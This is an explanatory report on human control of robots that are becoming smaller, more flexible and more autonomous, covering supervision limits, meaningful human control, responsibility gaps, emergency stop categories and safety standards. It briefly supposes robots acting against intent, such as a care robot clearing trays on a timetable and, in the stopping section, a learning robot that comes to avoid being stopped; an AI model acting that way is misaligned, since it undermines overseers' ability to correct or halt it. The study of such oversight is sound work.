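# Control and Dependence as Robots Become Smaller, More Flexible and More Autonomous

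## What is changing in robots, and the three questions it raises

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out physically. This includes a welding arm in a car plant, a vacuum cleaner that finds its own way around a flat, a driverless taxi and a humanoid (a robot shaped roughly like a person). Trade statistics use narrower terms. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade association, uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". The same organization defines a service robot as one that performs useful tasks for people or equipment, at home or at work. Neither definition depends on how the machine selects its next movement, which is where much of the recent change in robotics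 has occurred.

For decades most robots did one job in one place, following a program that a person had written line by line. Engineers are now building robots that are smaller, have bodies that bend or can handle a wider range of tasks, and choose more of their own actions. Some also keep learning while in use. These changes make it less obvious whether people can direct and stop a robot, whether its behaviour will suit the people around it, and how much its owner relies on the company that supplies it.

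### From sensing to movement

Every robot runs a loop. Sensors, such as cameras and the encoders that measure joint angles, register the state of the robot and its surroundings. A program or a neural network selects an action, motors carry it out, and the sensors register the result, which starts the next round. Engineers use the term "policy" for the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does.

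In a traditional factory arm, the middle step is almost empty. A programmer guides the arm through a series of positions or types them in, and the controller stores a path q(t), where q is the set of joint angles and t is the time since the start of the cycle. The arm then repeats that path. The controller uses sensors to compare each joint angle with the planned one and correct the difference, but nothing that happens in the room changes the plan, so the arm follows the same path even if a worker leans into it. Factories therefore put such arms in cages, with a gate that cuts the power when someone opens it. This arrangement is crude, but anyone can find out what the arm will do next by reading the program.

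A vision-language-action model replaces the stored path. It is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Its policy is a = π(o, ℓ), where a is the action, o is what the robot observes and ℓ is the instruction. The same instruction therefore leads to different movements in a tidy kitchen and in a cluttered one.

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes control in vision-language-action models as next-token prediction, the method behind chatbots. The network cuts each camera image into small patches and the instruction into pieces of words, then converts each piece, or token, into a list of numbers. From this sequence it predicts a piece of movement, as a chatbot predicts the next piece of text. In one common design, developers divide the range of each possible motion, such as the hand's forward travel, into a few hundred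 steps and give each step its own token. A short string of tokens can then mean "two centimetres forward, wrist level, fingers closing". Other designs output a smooth trajectory directly. In either case, a conventional controller converts the output into motor commands, the robot moves a little, the cameras take new images, and the network predicts again.

The model learns this ability from examples. Developers collect recordings of robots at work, often while a person steers the machine by remote control (teleoperation), and adjust the model until its predictions match the recorded movements. Because nobody writes rules for tasks such as picking up a cup, developers have to test the robot to find out what it will do in an unfamiliar room. Perlo and colleagues note that the model can misidentify an object in view and then produce a plausible but unsafe plan based on that mistake.

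A current system shows how much a robot can now do from a single instruction. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a family of models that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. In one demonstration, a person asks Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and places it in the bin. The vision-language-action model produces the movements. For longer jobs, a separate reasoning model breaks the request into steps and tracks progress. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes this second model as a specialist in planning and coordinating with people. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* shows the same reasoning model directing Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a snack. The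 model does this by calling the robot's existing functions for navigation and arm movement.

Such a system thus has an outer loop that plans and checks and an inner loop that moves the limbs. Parada says the longer tasks take several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, to which a person may contribute only one sentence. Constantin (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that, by the developer's own figures, the robots remain slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

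### Size, flexibility and autonomy

Robots are becoming smaller, more flexible and more autonomous. These changes can occur separately, and they cause different problems.

Size is the simplest of the three changes. The G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, is about 1.3 metres tall, and Counterpoint Research (2026) names it as one of the two workhorses of a growing market for small humanoids. Its small size does not make it autonomous, since a person can drive it with a handheld controller. Microrobots are much smaller, measuring less than one millimetre across. Smaller robots fit into more places, including some where people will find them harder to see or reach.

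A robot can be flexible because its body bends, as in a soft robot, or because nobody has fixed its range of tasks in advance. It can have one kind of flexibility without the other. A soft rubber gripper may repeat a single motion on a packing line for years, while Apollo 2, which has rigid limbs, can tie knots, seal a plastic bag or put away a watering can. A robot can also do a wide range of tasks without being autonomous. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which carries a release from the robotics federation, notes that humanoids in current applications often need a human teleoperator. Such a robot can attempt any task its operator can do through it, but the operator chooses every movement. An open range of tasks makes safety harder to test because no one can list every situation in advance.

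Autonomy is the degree to which a robot selects its actions without a person choosing or approving each one. The driverless taxi is the clearest example in daily use. It is the size of an ordinary car, has a rigid body and does one task, but it selects nearly all of its steering and braking by itself.

It is hard to make a robot both autonomous and able to do varied tasks, at least at a price customers will pay. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) describes an "impossible triangle" of autonomous operation, return on investment and generalization across several tasks. The firm expects humanoids to be semi-autonomous in the near term, with fixed rules or a human operator handling certain jobs. If that is right, many buyers will encounter the trends one at a time, and a safeguard that suits a teleoperated humanoid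 may be little use for an autonomous one of the same shape.

### Robots in use in late 2026

Most robots at work today are of the older kind. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number of industrial robots in use in 2025 at a record 5 million, up 9% in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, and the federation forecasts 655,000 for 2026. Sales of professional service robots reached almost 250,000 in 2025, according to the release on LiveNews.co.nz. Nearly half of these move goods, and customers in the United States now mostly rent robots as a service instead of buying them.

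Humanoids attract far more attention than their numbers would suggest, and the counts are unreliable. For 2024, *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives about 2,500 shipped, while Interact Analysis counts fewer than 2,000 produced. The estimates for 2025 differ more. Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's count of more than 13,000 shipped, CGTN's *IDC report* (2026) gives about 18,000 from a rival firm, and Interact Analysis puts production above 20,000. The robotics federation counts about 7,000, but it includes only robots taller than 140 centimetres and leaves out those meant for research or entertainment. The height limit makes a large difference, since only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 humanoids that the Chinese maker AGIBOT shipped in 2025 were full-size.

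Figures for humanoid robots in 2026 differ widely, even for the first half of the year, which has already passed. For those six months, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (TechRepublic, 2026) cites an estimate of 19,100, and Counterpoint Research counts more than 22,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's figure of more than 40,000 for China alone. For the whole year, Berg Insight projects 16,000 (reported by I-Connect007), Counterpoint projects 50,000 or more, and Rachman and colleagues quote a figure of around 82,000. The lowest projection can probably be set aside because it is below both of the lower half-year counts. The highest looks reachable only if the Chinese committee is right about the first half. The safest estimate is about 50,000, which would still be less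 than a tenth of the industrial robot installations expected that year.

Interact Analysis found that only around 10% of the humanoids built in 2025 went into real-world applications, and most of these were small trials that depended on subsidies, strategic investors or business partners. Tao and Zhang report the committee's view that the sector has since moved past small trials into routine deployment. That view fits poorly with Counterpoint's breakdown of shipments in the first half of 2026, in which more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, about 19% to service and guidance, and only 18% to factories and warehouses.

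Rachman and colleagues distinguish robots already in use from those still being developed. Robot mowers, vacuum cleaners, warehouse sorters and driverless taxis are in ordinary use. Four-legged robots that patrol oil refineries are in early production. Medical assistants and companions are early attempts, and humanoids that tidy homes are still prototypes. In their account, poor reliability holds back the more versatile machines. Building a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time is a technical feat, but a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day at that rate makes 100 mistakes.

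### Control, alignment and dependence

Suppose a company running several care homes has bought 200 mobile robots. They bring water, carry meal trays, restock cupboards and collect laundry, much like the humanoids in a scenario that Rachman and colleagues set in 2036. All 200 run the same vision-language-action model, which one supplier provides and updates. Each part of this invented example has some counterpart in existing products or prototypes. At the error rate above, the fleet would make 200 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 20,000 mistakes a day. Most would be trivial, such as a missed grasp on a pillowcase, but some would involve hot drinks and frail people.

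This fleet raises three questions. The first is about control, meaning whether the staff can direct the robots and stop them when they need to. The second is about alignment, meaning whether what a robot does agrees with what the people affected by it intend and value. The third is about dependence, which means relying on something that would be harmful to lose and that the company could not soon replace.

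A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose every robot stops as soon as a carer presses a button, but the model controlling them has learned to keep to a timetable and clears away trays before slow eaters have finished. The fleet can be stopped, but it is misaligned. The button protects residents only if someone notices the problem in time, and a resident whose meal is taken away half eaten may not complain.

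Robots could treat residents just as the residents and their families would wish, in a building where the stop signal does not reach the upper floor. A robot that cannot be stopped is therefore not necessarily misaligned. Its policy may be to obey every stop signal, but no signal will reach it if the radio link has failed or nobody is close enough to press the button. No one would see the difference between these robots and stoppable ones until an update or a strange situation made their behaviour worse.

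In a third version, each robot behaves well and stops on command, but the supplier goes bankrupt, doubles its fee or withdraws the model. The homes have arranged their shifts around 200 robots and have no other model ready to run on them.

The three questions are separate, but a problem with one can make another worse. For example, dependence on robots can weaken control over them even if the robots don't change. A manager with too few carers to do the work by hand will hesitate to stop the whole fleet over a suspected fault, even if the stop button works.

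Perlo and colleagues divide the field differently, by kind of harm. Their taxonomy of risks from embodied AI (AI systems that perceive and act in the physical world) has four parts:

- physical risks, from accidents or from people who misuse a robot or subvert its safeguards
- informational risks, which are violations of privacy and the spread of false information
- economic risks, covering lost jobs, inequality and the concentration of power
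- social risks, among them discrimination, unclear liability, opaque decisions and unhealthy attachments to machines

These categories group risks by the harm that results, whereas control, alignment and dependence concern what failed, so the same kind of harm can raise different questions. If a robot scalds a resident with coffee, the harm is classed in the taxonomy as accidental and physical. The cause may be a failure of alignment, if the model handed a full cup to someone with a tremor, or of control, if a carer saw the danger but could not stop the robot. Perlo and colleagues describe a similar alignment failure, in which a humanoid does not understand why a full glass of milk should not go on a tilted table. Discrimination and false information are also mostly alignment problems. Unclear liability is closer to control, since it is hard to hold anyone responsible for an action that no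 person chose or could have prevented. Job loss falls largely outside all three questions.

The taxonomy covers dependence under the concentration of power, where Perlo and colleagues warn that consumers may come to rely on the owners of robots for goods and services. The care company, by contrast, owns all 200 of its robots outright but depends on the supplier of the model, without which it cannot run them for long.

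## What it means for a person to control a robot

A company that owns a robot has the right to control it, but several people usually share the means of doing so. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, lists five things that control can involve: the robot's behaviour matches a person's values or instructions, and the person understands the robot, can monitor it, can intervene, and can change it or shut it down. A person may have a lot of one kind of control and none of another. In the invented care company with 200 robots, a carer on the ward can stop a robot, a supervisor at a screen can watch it, and only the supplier can change its model, while perhaps nobody understands in detail why it picks up one cup before another.

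Nyholm adds that control can be more or less robust, depending on the range of circumstances in which it holds. A skilled driver keeps control of a car in heavy rain that might make a poor driver lose it. Similarly, a carer who can easily stop a robot during a fully staffed lunch may be unable to stop it when covering two floors alone at three in the morning.

### Steering, supervising and vetoing

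Under direct control, a person chooses each of the robot's movements. If a teleoperator steering a humanoid's arm looks away, for example, the work stops. Under supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches and steps in when needed, while the robot handles the moment-to-moment actions. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes a range of control over several drones, from flying them by hand to planning missions and changing goals. People who fly by hand can manage fewer drones because steering takes attention away from planning.

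Nyholm compares turning a steering wheel with giving directions to a chauffeur. The passenger controls where the car goes, but only as long as the chauffeur is willing and able to follow instructions. A supervisor relies on a robot's policy in a similar way. If she asks for tea in room 12, the policy has to turn her request into the right few hundred movements.

A veto is a narrower power: the robot announces an action and carries it out unless a person objects in time. In one version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, once the conditions for an attack were met, the software gave the operator 30 seconds to cancel before it automatically armed and fired the drones' weapons. An operator can use a veto to block an action but not to choose a better one. The robot also goes ahead if nobody responds, even if that is because the supervisor has fallen asleep.

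Requiring approval reverses the default, since the robot does nothing until the person agrees. This is safer when the supervisor is absent but hardly practical for individual movements. If a robot makes 10,000 movements a day and each approval takes three seconds, one person would spend more than eight hours a day approving them. Approval is therefore realistic only for larger units of work, such as a whole delivery, within which the robot chooses its own movements.

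### Meaningful human control

A person can hold any of these powers without knowing enough to use it well. The phrase "meaningful human control" is meant to exclude such cases. It comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed under the UN Convention on Conventional Weapons.

Policymakers used the phrase "meaningful human control" for years without an agreed meaning. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed one, based on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this to machines by treating a robot as part of the process through which people act. It sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called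 tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour should differ accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was actually detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The care robot that clears trays by the timetable makes the same kind of error, because it tracks the clock instead of whether residents have finished eating.

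Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organization can fail this condition without anyone meaning harm. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

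Neither condition requires someone to be watching when the robot acts. Meeting both does not guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is culpable because of that control.

A supervisor who approves every action without understanding it is a hard case for both conditions. Suppose a care robot must ask permission before each delivery, and its supervisor always clicks "yes". She has complete formal control, because the robot can deliver nothing without her approval. But she would approve even handing a full cup of coffee to a resident with a tremor. Since her answer never depends on the facts, the robot behaves exactly as it would if it didn't have to ask.

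The system could still pass the tracking test, because the definition allows the relevant reasons to come from designers or lawmakers as well as operators. If the supplier has trained the robot to recognise a tremor and half-fill the cup, it responds to the right reasons without any contribution from the supervisor. Without that training, the system fails the test, and a log full of approvals makes the failure harder to see.

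The supervisor cannot satisfy the tracing condition, since she does not know what the robot can do. Someone else might, such as a fleet manager who has tested the robots thoroughly and expects to answer for them. But her approvals make it less likely that such a person exists, because the engineers believe that a human is checking and the manager sees her sign-off beside every delivery.

The supervisor may still be partly responsible. A drunk driver is to blame for a crash he was in no state to avoid, because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that operators of a system have a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot should before a flight. The supervisor is partly at fault if she turned down training, but the company is at fault if it gave her no training and four seconds per decision.

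The two conditions are better for showing that a person only appears to have control than for confirming that they really have it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. A family, a nurse and an accountant might give different answers about a care robot.

### When the machine is faster than its supervisor

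A supervisor who understands her robots well may still understand a particular action too late. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), saw this problem long before there were robots in homes. The argument of Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

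1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster than people.
2. People may be able to understand any machine eventually, but perhaps not until after it has finished its task.
3. Learning widens this gap, because the designer and the operator lose sight of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.
4. To prevent a disaster, people need more than a control that would change the machine's course. They also need information that tells them to use it.
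5. People may therefore not know when to switch a fast machine off until it is too late, so they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they want.

Wiener illustrated the third premise with existing programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He illustrated the fourth with locomotor ataxia, a neurological disorder in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. A supervisor who has a working stop button but no idea what the robot is about to do has much the same problem.

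The argument comes down to a comparison of times. A person can prevent a harm only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(act) < t(harm),

where t(harm) is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the point at which the damage can no longer be undone. An emergency stop shortens only the third of the times on the left.

A person has more time to intervene when a robot moves slowly. A robot hand moving at one metre per second covers the last 30 centimetres to a resident's face in 0.3 seconds, which is too fast for most people to see the danger and press a button. At a tenth of that speed, a carer has three seconds. But slowness helps only while the harm depends on how fast the robot moves. It doesn't slow the fall of a cup that has slipped from the gripper.

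Slowing a machine down also does little to help when the person controlling it lacks information. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Nothing in that factory needs to move quickly. Wiener observed that the problem arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. A slower production line would leave the owner with fewer unsold bottles, but he would still need earlier sales figures to know when to stop.

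With advance limits, people don't have to race the robots, because they set the limits when there is time to think. The care company can cap the robots' speed near residents, limit their grip and keep them out of stairwells. It can also change the building instead of the robots. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that if automated cars cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city could keep the cars under meaningful control by giving cars and cyclists separate lanes.

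Such limits work well when someone has foreseen the harm and can describe it in terms the robot can measure, such as speed, force or position. They work less well for a robot whose tasks are not fixed in advance. Wiener compared automation to magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. Safety rules can be just as literal, so a robot forbidden to carry hot drinks might still carry hot soup.

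Wiener's conclusion therefore applies most strongly to actions that are fast, irreversible and unforeseen. Most of the fleet's 20,000 daily mistakes lack at least one of these properties. For example, someone can pick up a dropped pillowcase later. No supervisor can prevent or correct the few mistakes that have all three, so for those the company depends on the quality of the model.

### How many robots one person can supervise

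Even slow and harmless robots need some attention, and this limits how many of them one person can look after. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to put it right. Each robot takes up a share of the person's time equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

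robots per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a care robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, the formula gives 10 / 0.5 + 1 = 21 robots per supervisor. While the first robot works alone, the supervisor can help 20 others for 30 seconds each before the first needs help again. The company would need 10 people on duty for its 200 robots, since 200 / 21 is about 9.5.

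With 20 robots each, these 10 people would be busy 95% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy for more than 70% of the time. To stay under that level, each person could supervise only 14 robots, so the company would need 15 people.

The formula also assumes that robots need help one at a time and that the supervisor notices at once. In practice two robots may get stuck together, so one has to queue, or a robot may be in trouble for minutes before anyone realises. Cummings and Mitchell add these delays to the interaction time:

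robots per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

An average wait of one minute would cut the fan-out in the care example from 21 to 7, so the company would need 29 supervisors instead of 10.

To measure such delays, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Each person used one of four versions of the software, ranging from a plain table of times to a version that fired automatically unless the operator vetoed it. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. The longest delays by far came from problems the operator had not noticed, which averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. In the busier session, the delays reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

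The smallest reduction, 36%, was in the group with the veto, so even a high degree of automation did not remove the problem. The people who did worst had software that warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. It was meant to save the operators' attention, but they became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones already in trouble. This result is more telling than the exact percentages, which mean little with only three people per version. Cummings and Mitchell also warn against applying the percentages to other kinds of work.

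The time needed to understand a situation is harder to measure. A supervisor who turns to a stalled robot first has to work out where it is, what it was doing and for whom. Cummings and Mitchell could record when an operator selected a drone, but not when they understood its problem. In the care example, the 30 seconds have to cover all of this, which is probably too short if the robot has stopped halfway through helping someone out of a chair.

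*Modeling Workload Impact* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) found that the busier operators were, the longer vehicles waited for attention. A company that gives each supervisor more robots to save money will therefore lengthen some of the delays that limit how many she can handle. Too little work is also a risk, because bored supervisors stop paying attention and, over months, may lose the skill to step in. The formula fails if a shared fault makes many robots need help at once.

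Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fan-Out Revisited* that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long its supervisor thinks it can. If robots can manage alone for ten minutes, a nervous supervisor who checks each one every three minutes can look after only seven. A supervisor who trusts a robot for 20 minutes will leave it struggling for half of that time. In their experiment, the two most common older models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

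A company could try to raise the fan-out by slowing its robots down. Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot takes longer to reach the point where it needs help, so people can ignore it for longer. At half speed, the care robots might run for 20 minutes unattended, and one person could in theory supervise 41. But the company would then need 400 robots to do the same work, and at 41 robots per person it would still need 10 people.

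### Who is responsible when nobody could have known

If one of these supervisors misses a robot's mistake and a resident is hurt, it may be unclear who is responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that nobody may be responsible when the machine can learn. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between courses of action. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by specifying how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

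A learning machine breaks this arrangement because its behaviour can change after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a robot pet that discovers it can save its battery by galloping and then runs into a small child. The parents did not teach it to gallop, and the maker could not have predicted that it would. Even before such a machine starts learning in use, its makers cannot tell what it has learned by inspecting its neural network. Matthias concludes that neither the maker nor the user has enough control to be justly blamed. He doubts that society will give up such machines, so he expects this gap in responsibility to widen.

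One weakness in the argument is that using an unpredictable machine is a choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot predict the result but is responsible for it because they chose to rely on chance. Matthias allows that a maker might be at fault for selling an adaptive machine without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate matter and suggests that there may have been no safer machine to sell. That defence is plausible for a lift that has to adapt to the traffic in a tall building. It is weaker for a robot pet, because nobody needs one that gallops around a flat with a toddler in it.

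Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues, contrary to Matthias, that too many people are responsible. He considers a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The parents can reasonably expect him to explain what happened and assure them that he took care. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. If the lorry drives itself, the software engineers, the testers, the designers of the warning display and the user may all be answerable in the same way.

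Kiener and Matthias disagree less than their titles suggest. Kiener leaves open the possibility that nobody deserves blame, which was Matthias's main worry, but argues that people can owe an explanation without deserving blame. He thinks the practical difficulty is that too many people owe one. If a family can demand an explanation from five companies, each company may refer them to the other four.

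Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divided the responsibility gap into four kinds. There may be no one to blame, no one who can explain their own part in the harm, no official who answers to the public, or no one who feels obliged to prevent the next accident. Compensation fills none of these gaps, although it is often what an injured person needs first.

Courts can award compensation without settling the philosophical dispute. If a care robot scalds a resident, she may sue the care company for negligence, but she must show that it failed to take reasonable care, for instance by giving each supervisor too many robots. She may also have a product liability claim against the manufacturer, which in many countries must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful. Criminal liability is harder to establish because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, it usually requires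 knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A conviction is therefore unlikely when nobody foresaw the accident.

Liability for robots depends largely on what counts as "defective". A model that gets 99% of its movements right may be the best available, and it is unclear whether each of its mistakes is a defect. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and lists a product's ability to keep learning among the factors courts should consider. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so courts have yet to apply it to a robot. Perlo and colleagues reviewed policy in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom and found existing rules for robots ill-suited to highly autonomous machines that keep learning. They called for clearer liability.

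### Whether more control is always better

Nyholm questions whether more control over robots is always better. Part of his case is about safety, for which he borrows an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A self-driving car that obeys every spoken order will stop in the middle of a motorway if a passenger tells it to, and may cause a pile-up. A care robot that obeyed everyone would be similarly dangerous, since a confused resident might ask it for another resident's pills.

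Nyholm argues, more unusually, that the value of control depends on who controls whom or what. People admire self-control for its own sake and condemn control over other people. If a robot carries out its user's goals, controlling it may be a kind of self-control, and a hospital that keeps control of its machines shows a similar virtue. But if a robot looks and acts like a person, complete control over it may symbolise something ugly, even though Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours. This creates a dilemma, because losing control of a humanoid robot may be unsafe, while keeping complete control may be distasteful. He recommends giving robots a human form only when there is a strong reason to do so.

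The argument is more convincing about safety than about symbolism. People want considerable control over a robot within a role, but hardly anyone wants complete control, because a robot that needs directing in every detail saves no work. Employers, teachers and parents exercise considerable control within a role over other people every day without doing wrong. A carer who tells a humanoid to put down a cup is acting more like a shift manager than a slave owner. If the cup is full of hot coffee, the symbolic harm is small compared with the benefit of having a robot that obeys.

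Nyholm's question of who controls whom still helps the care company decide whose orders its robots should follow, and about what. A resident should be able to send a robot out of her room, but her visitors should not be able to use its cameras to watch her neighbours. The supplier can change the behaviour of all 200 robots overnight, which gives it more control over daily life in the homes than any resident or visitor has.

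## Stopping a robot

Whoever has authority over a robot may need to stop it immediately. A traditional factory arm is easy to stop, because a button cuts the power and the arm stays where it is. But cutting the power to a robot that balances on two legs or is holding a person may hurt someone. A robot that learns may also come to avoid situations in which people stop it.

### Three kinds of stop

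IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a manufacturer of robot arms, describes them briefly:

- category 0: the machine loses power to its motors immediately
- category 1: the motors bring the machine to a controlled halt, and then the power goes off
- category 2: the motors bring the machine to a controlled halt and keep their power, so they can hold its position

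A category 0 stop is uncontrolled, meaning nothing steers the machine once the power is off. On the industrial arms covered by ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the motors brake the arm in a category 1 stop, and the controller cuts their power after about a second. The choice between categories depends on a risk assessment of the machine, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*.

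The choice is narrower for emergency stops. JVL, a servo motor maker, explains in a manual that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1 and must override all other machine functions. Every emergency stop therefore ends with the motors unpowered. Holding a position under power would be risky in an emergency because a faulty controller could set the machine moving again. Cutting power works well for a factory arm, which is bolted to the floor and usually has spring-loaded brakes that clamp its joints when the current stops.

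### Why a two-legged robot falls

A standing humanoid keeps its balance much as a person does, by making small corrections all the time. If the power goes, its knees and ankles go slack and it collapses. Brakes on the joints would not save it in mid-stride, because a statue in that pose would topple too. If the legs are stiff and the robot tips over the edge of one foot, its lean grows roughly as

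θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t / √(h/g)),

where θ₀ is how far it already leans beyond the point of balance, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a centre of mass one metre up, √(h/g) is about 0.32 seconds, so a lean of 2 degrees becomes about 23 degrees within a second. That leaves a carer standing beside it very little time to move.

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of the American company's humanoid, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop at first. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but if communication with it failed, the robot fell over. Agility later put a safety controller on board, a dedicated industrial computer that can step in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. The company also added a category 1 stop, so that Digit comes to a controlled halt before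 it loses power, or when it loses contact.

On older machines, a broken connection can cut the power, so most faults end in a stop. A legged robot needs its computer, battery and legs to keep working for a few more seconds to stop without falling. If one of these caused the emergency, the robot may still fall. Agility did not consider its improved stops sufficient to protect people nearby, and it kept every Digit robot at customers' sites behind physical barriers.

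### Safe states

A stopped robot is in a safe state if it causes no further harm. A factory arm is usually safe once it is motionless and unpowered. For other robots, the safe state depends on the task, and sometimes on how much of it they have done.

Suppose one of the care company's robots is lifting a resident from her bed to a wheelchair when a carer presses the stop button. Cutting the power immediately could drop her. Brakes might prevent the fall but would leave her hanging until someone released them. Holding the position under power is better for a minute or two, but the resident may be in pain and the battery will run down. She is safe only when a bed or chair supports her full weight, so the robot has to finish moving her to the wheelchair or return her to the bed before it can switch off.

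A pan of hot oil is easier in one respect, because a robot can hold it still for a long time without hurting anyone. But the pan will spill if the robot loses power, and it is safe only on a level, heatproof surface. To reach one, the robot may have to carry the oil across the kitchen, which could be what alarmed the carer.

The time needed to stop a robot includes the time the robot takes to reach a safe state. If a robot needs eight seconds to lower a resident onto her bed, the carer has to notice trouble at least eight seconds earlier than she would with a machine that can safely stop where it is. Speed limits near people give her more time, but they also mean the robot takes longer to reach the bed. A better approach is to keep a safe state within easy reach throughout the task, for instance by lifting the resident only a few centimetres above the mattress.

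Designers can specify a safe state for stopping a robot when they know its task, but they can't specify one for every task if the range of tasks isn't fixed in advance. The robot then has to work out where to put whatever it is holding, using the same model whose mistake may have led to the stop. Microrobots and swarms may have no stop button, so they need other methods.

### What the ISO standards require

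The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1 covers what the manufacturer must build into the robot, and Part 2 covers the robot's integration into a workplace, as Mitsubishi Electric explains. Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

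In the new Part 1, ISO (2025) matches individual clauses to the requirements of European machinery law. These clauses cover normal and emergency stops, power failure, loss of stability, and operational stops, in which a machine stands still with its power on while a monitoring system checks that it stays still. Part 2 makes an emergency stop mandatory. IDEC, which makes safety switches, lists new sections on cybersecurity and on a single point of control, meaning that only one source at a time can set the robot moving.

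IBF Solutions reports that the European Union published both parts of the revised standard as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers that follow them can presume that they meet the legal requirements the standards cover. The care company would benefit little, because ISO (2025) excludes healthcare robots, household products and service robots that the public can access from Part 1. Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. In June 2026 ISO listed a revision of that standard as a final draft awaiting approval.

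None of these standards fully covers robots that balance. A proposal for a new ISO standard pointed out that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance, and ISO 13482 does not deal with industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill this gap by covering industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, identifies the central difficulty as designing safety systems for machines that can lose their stability.

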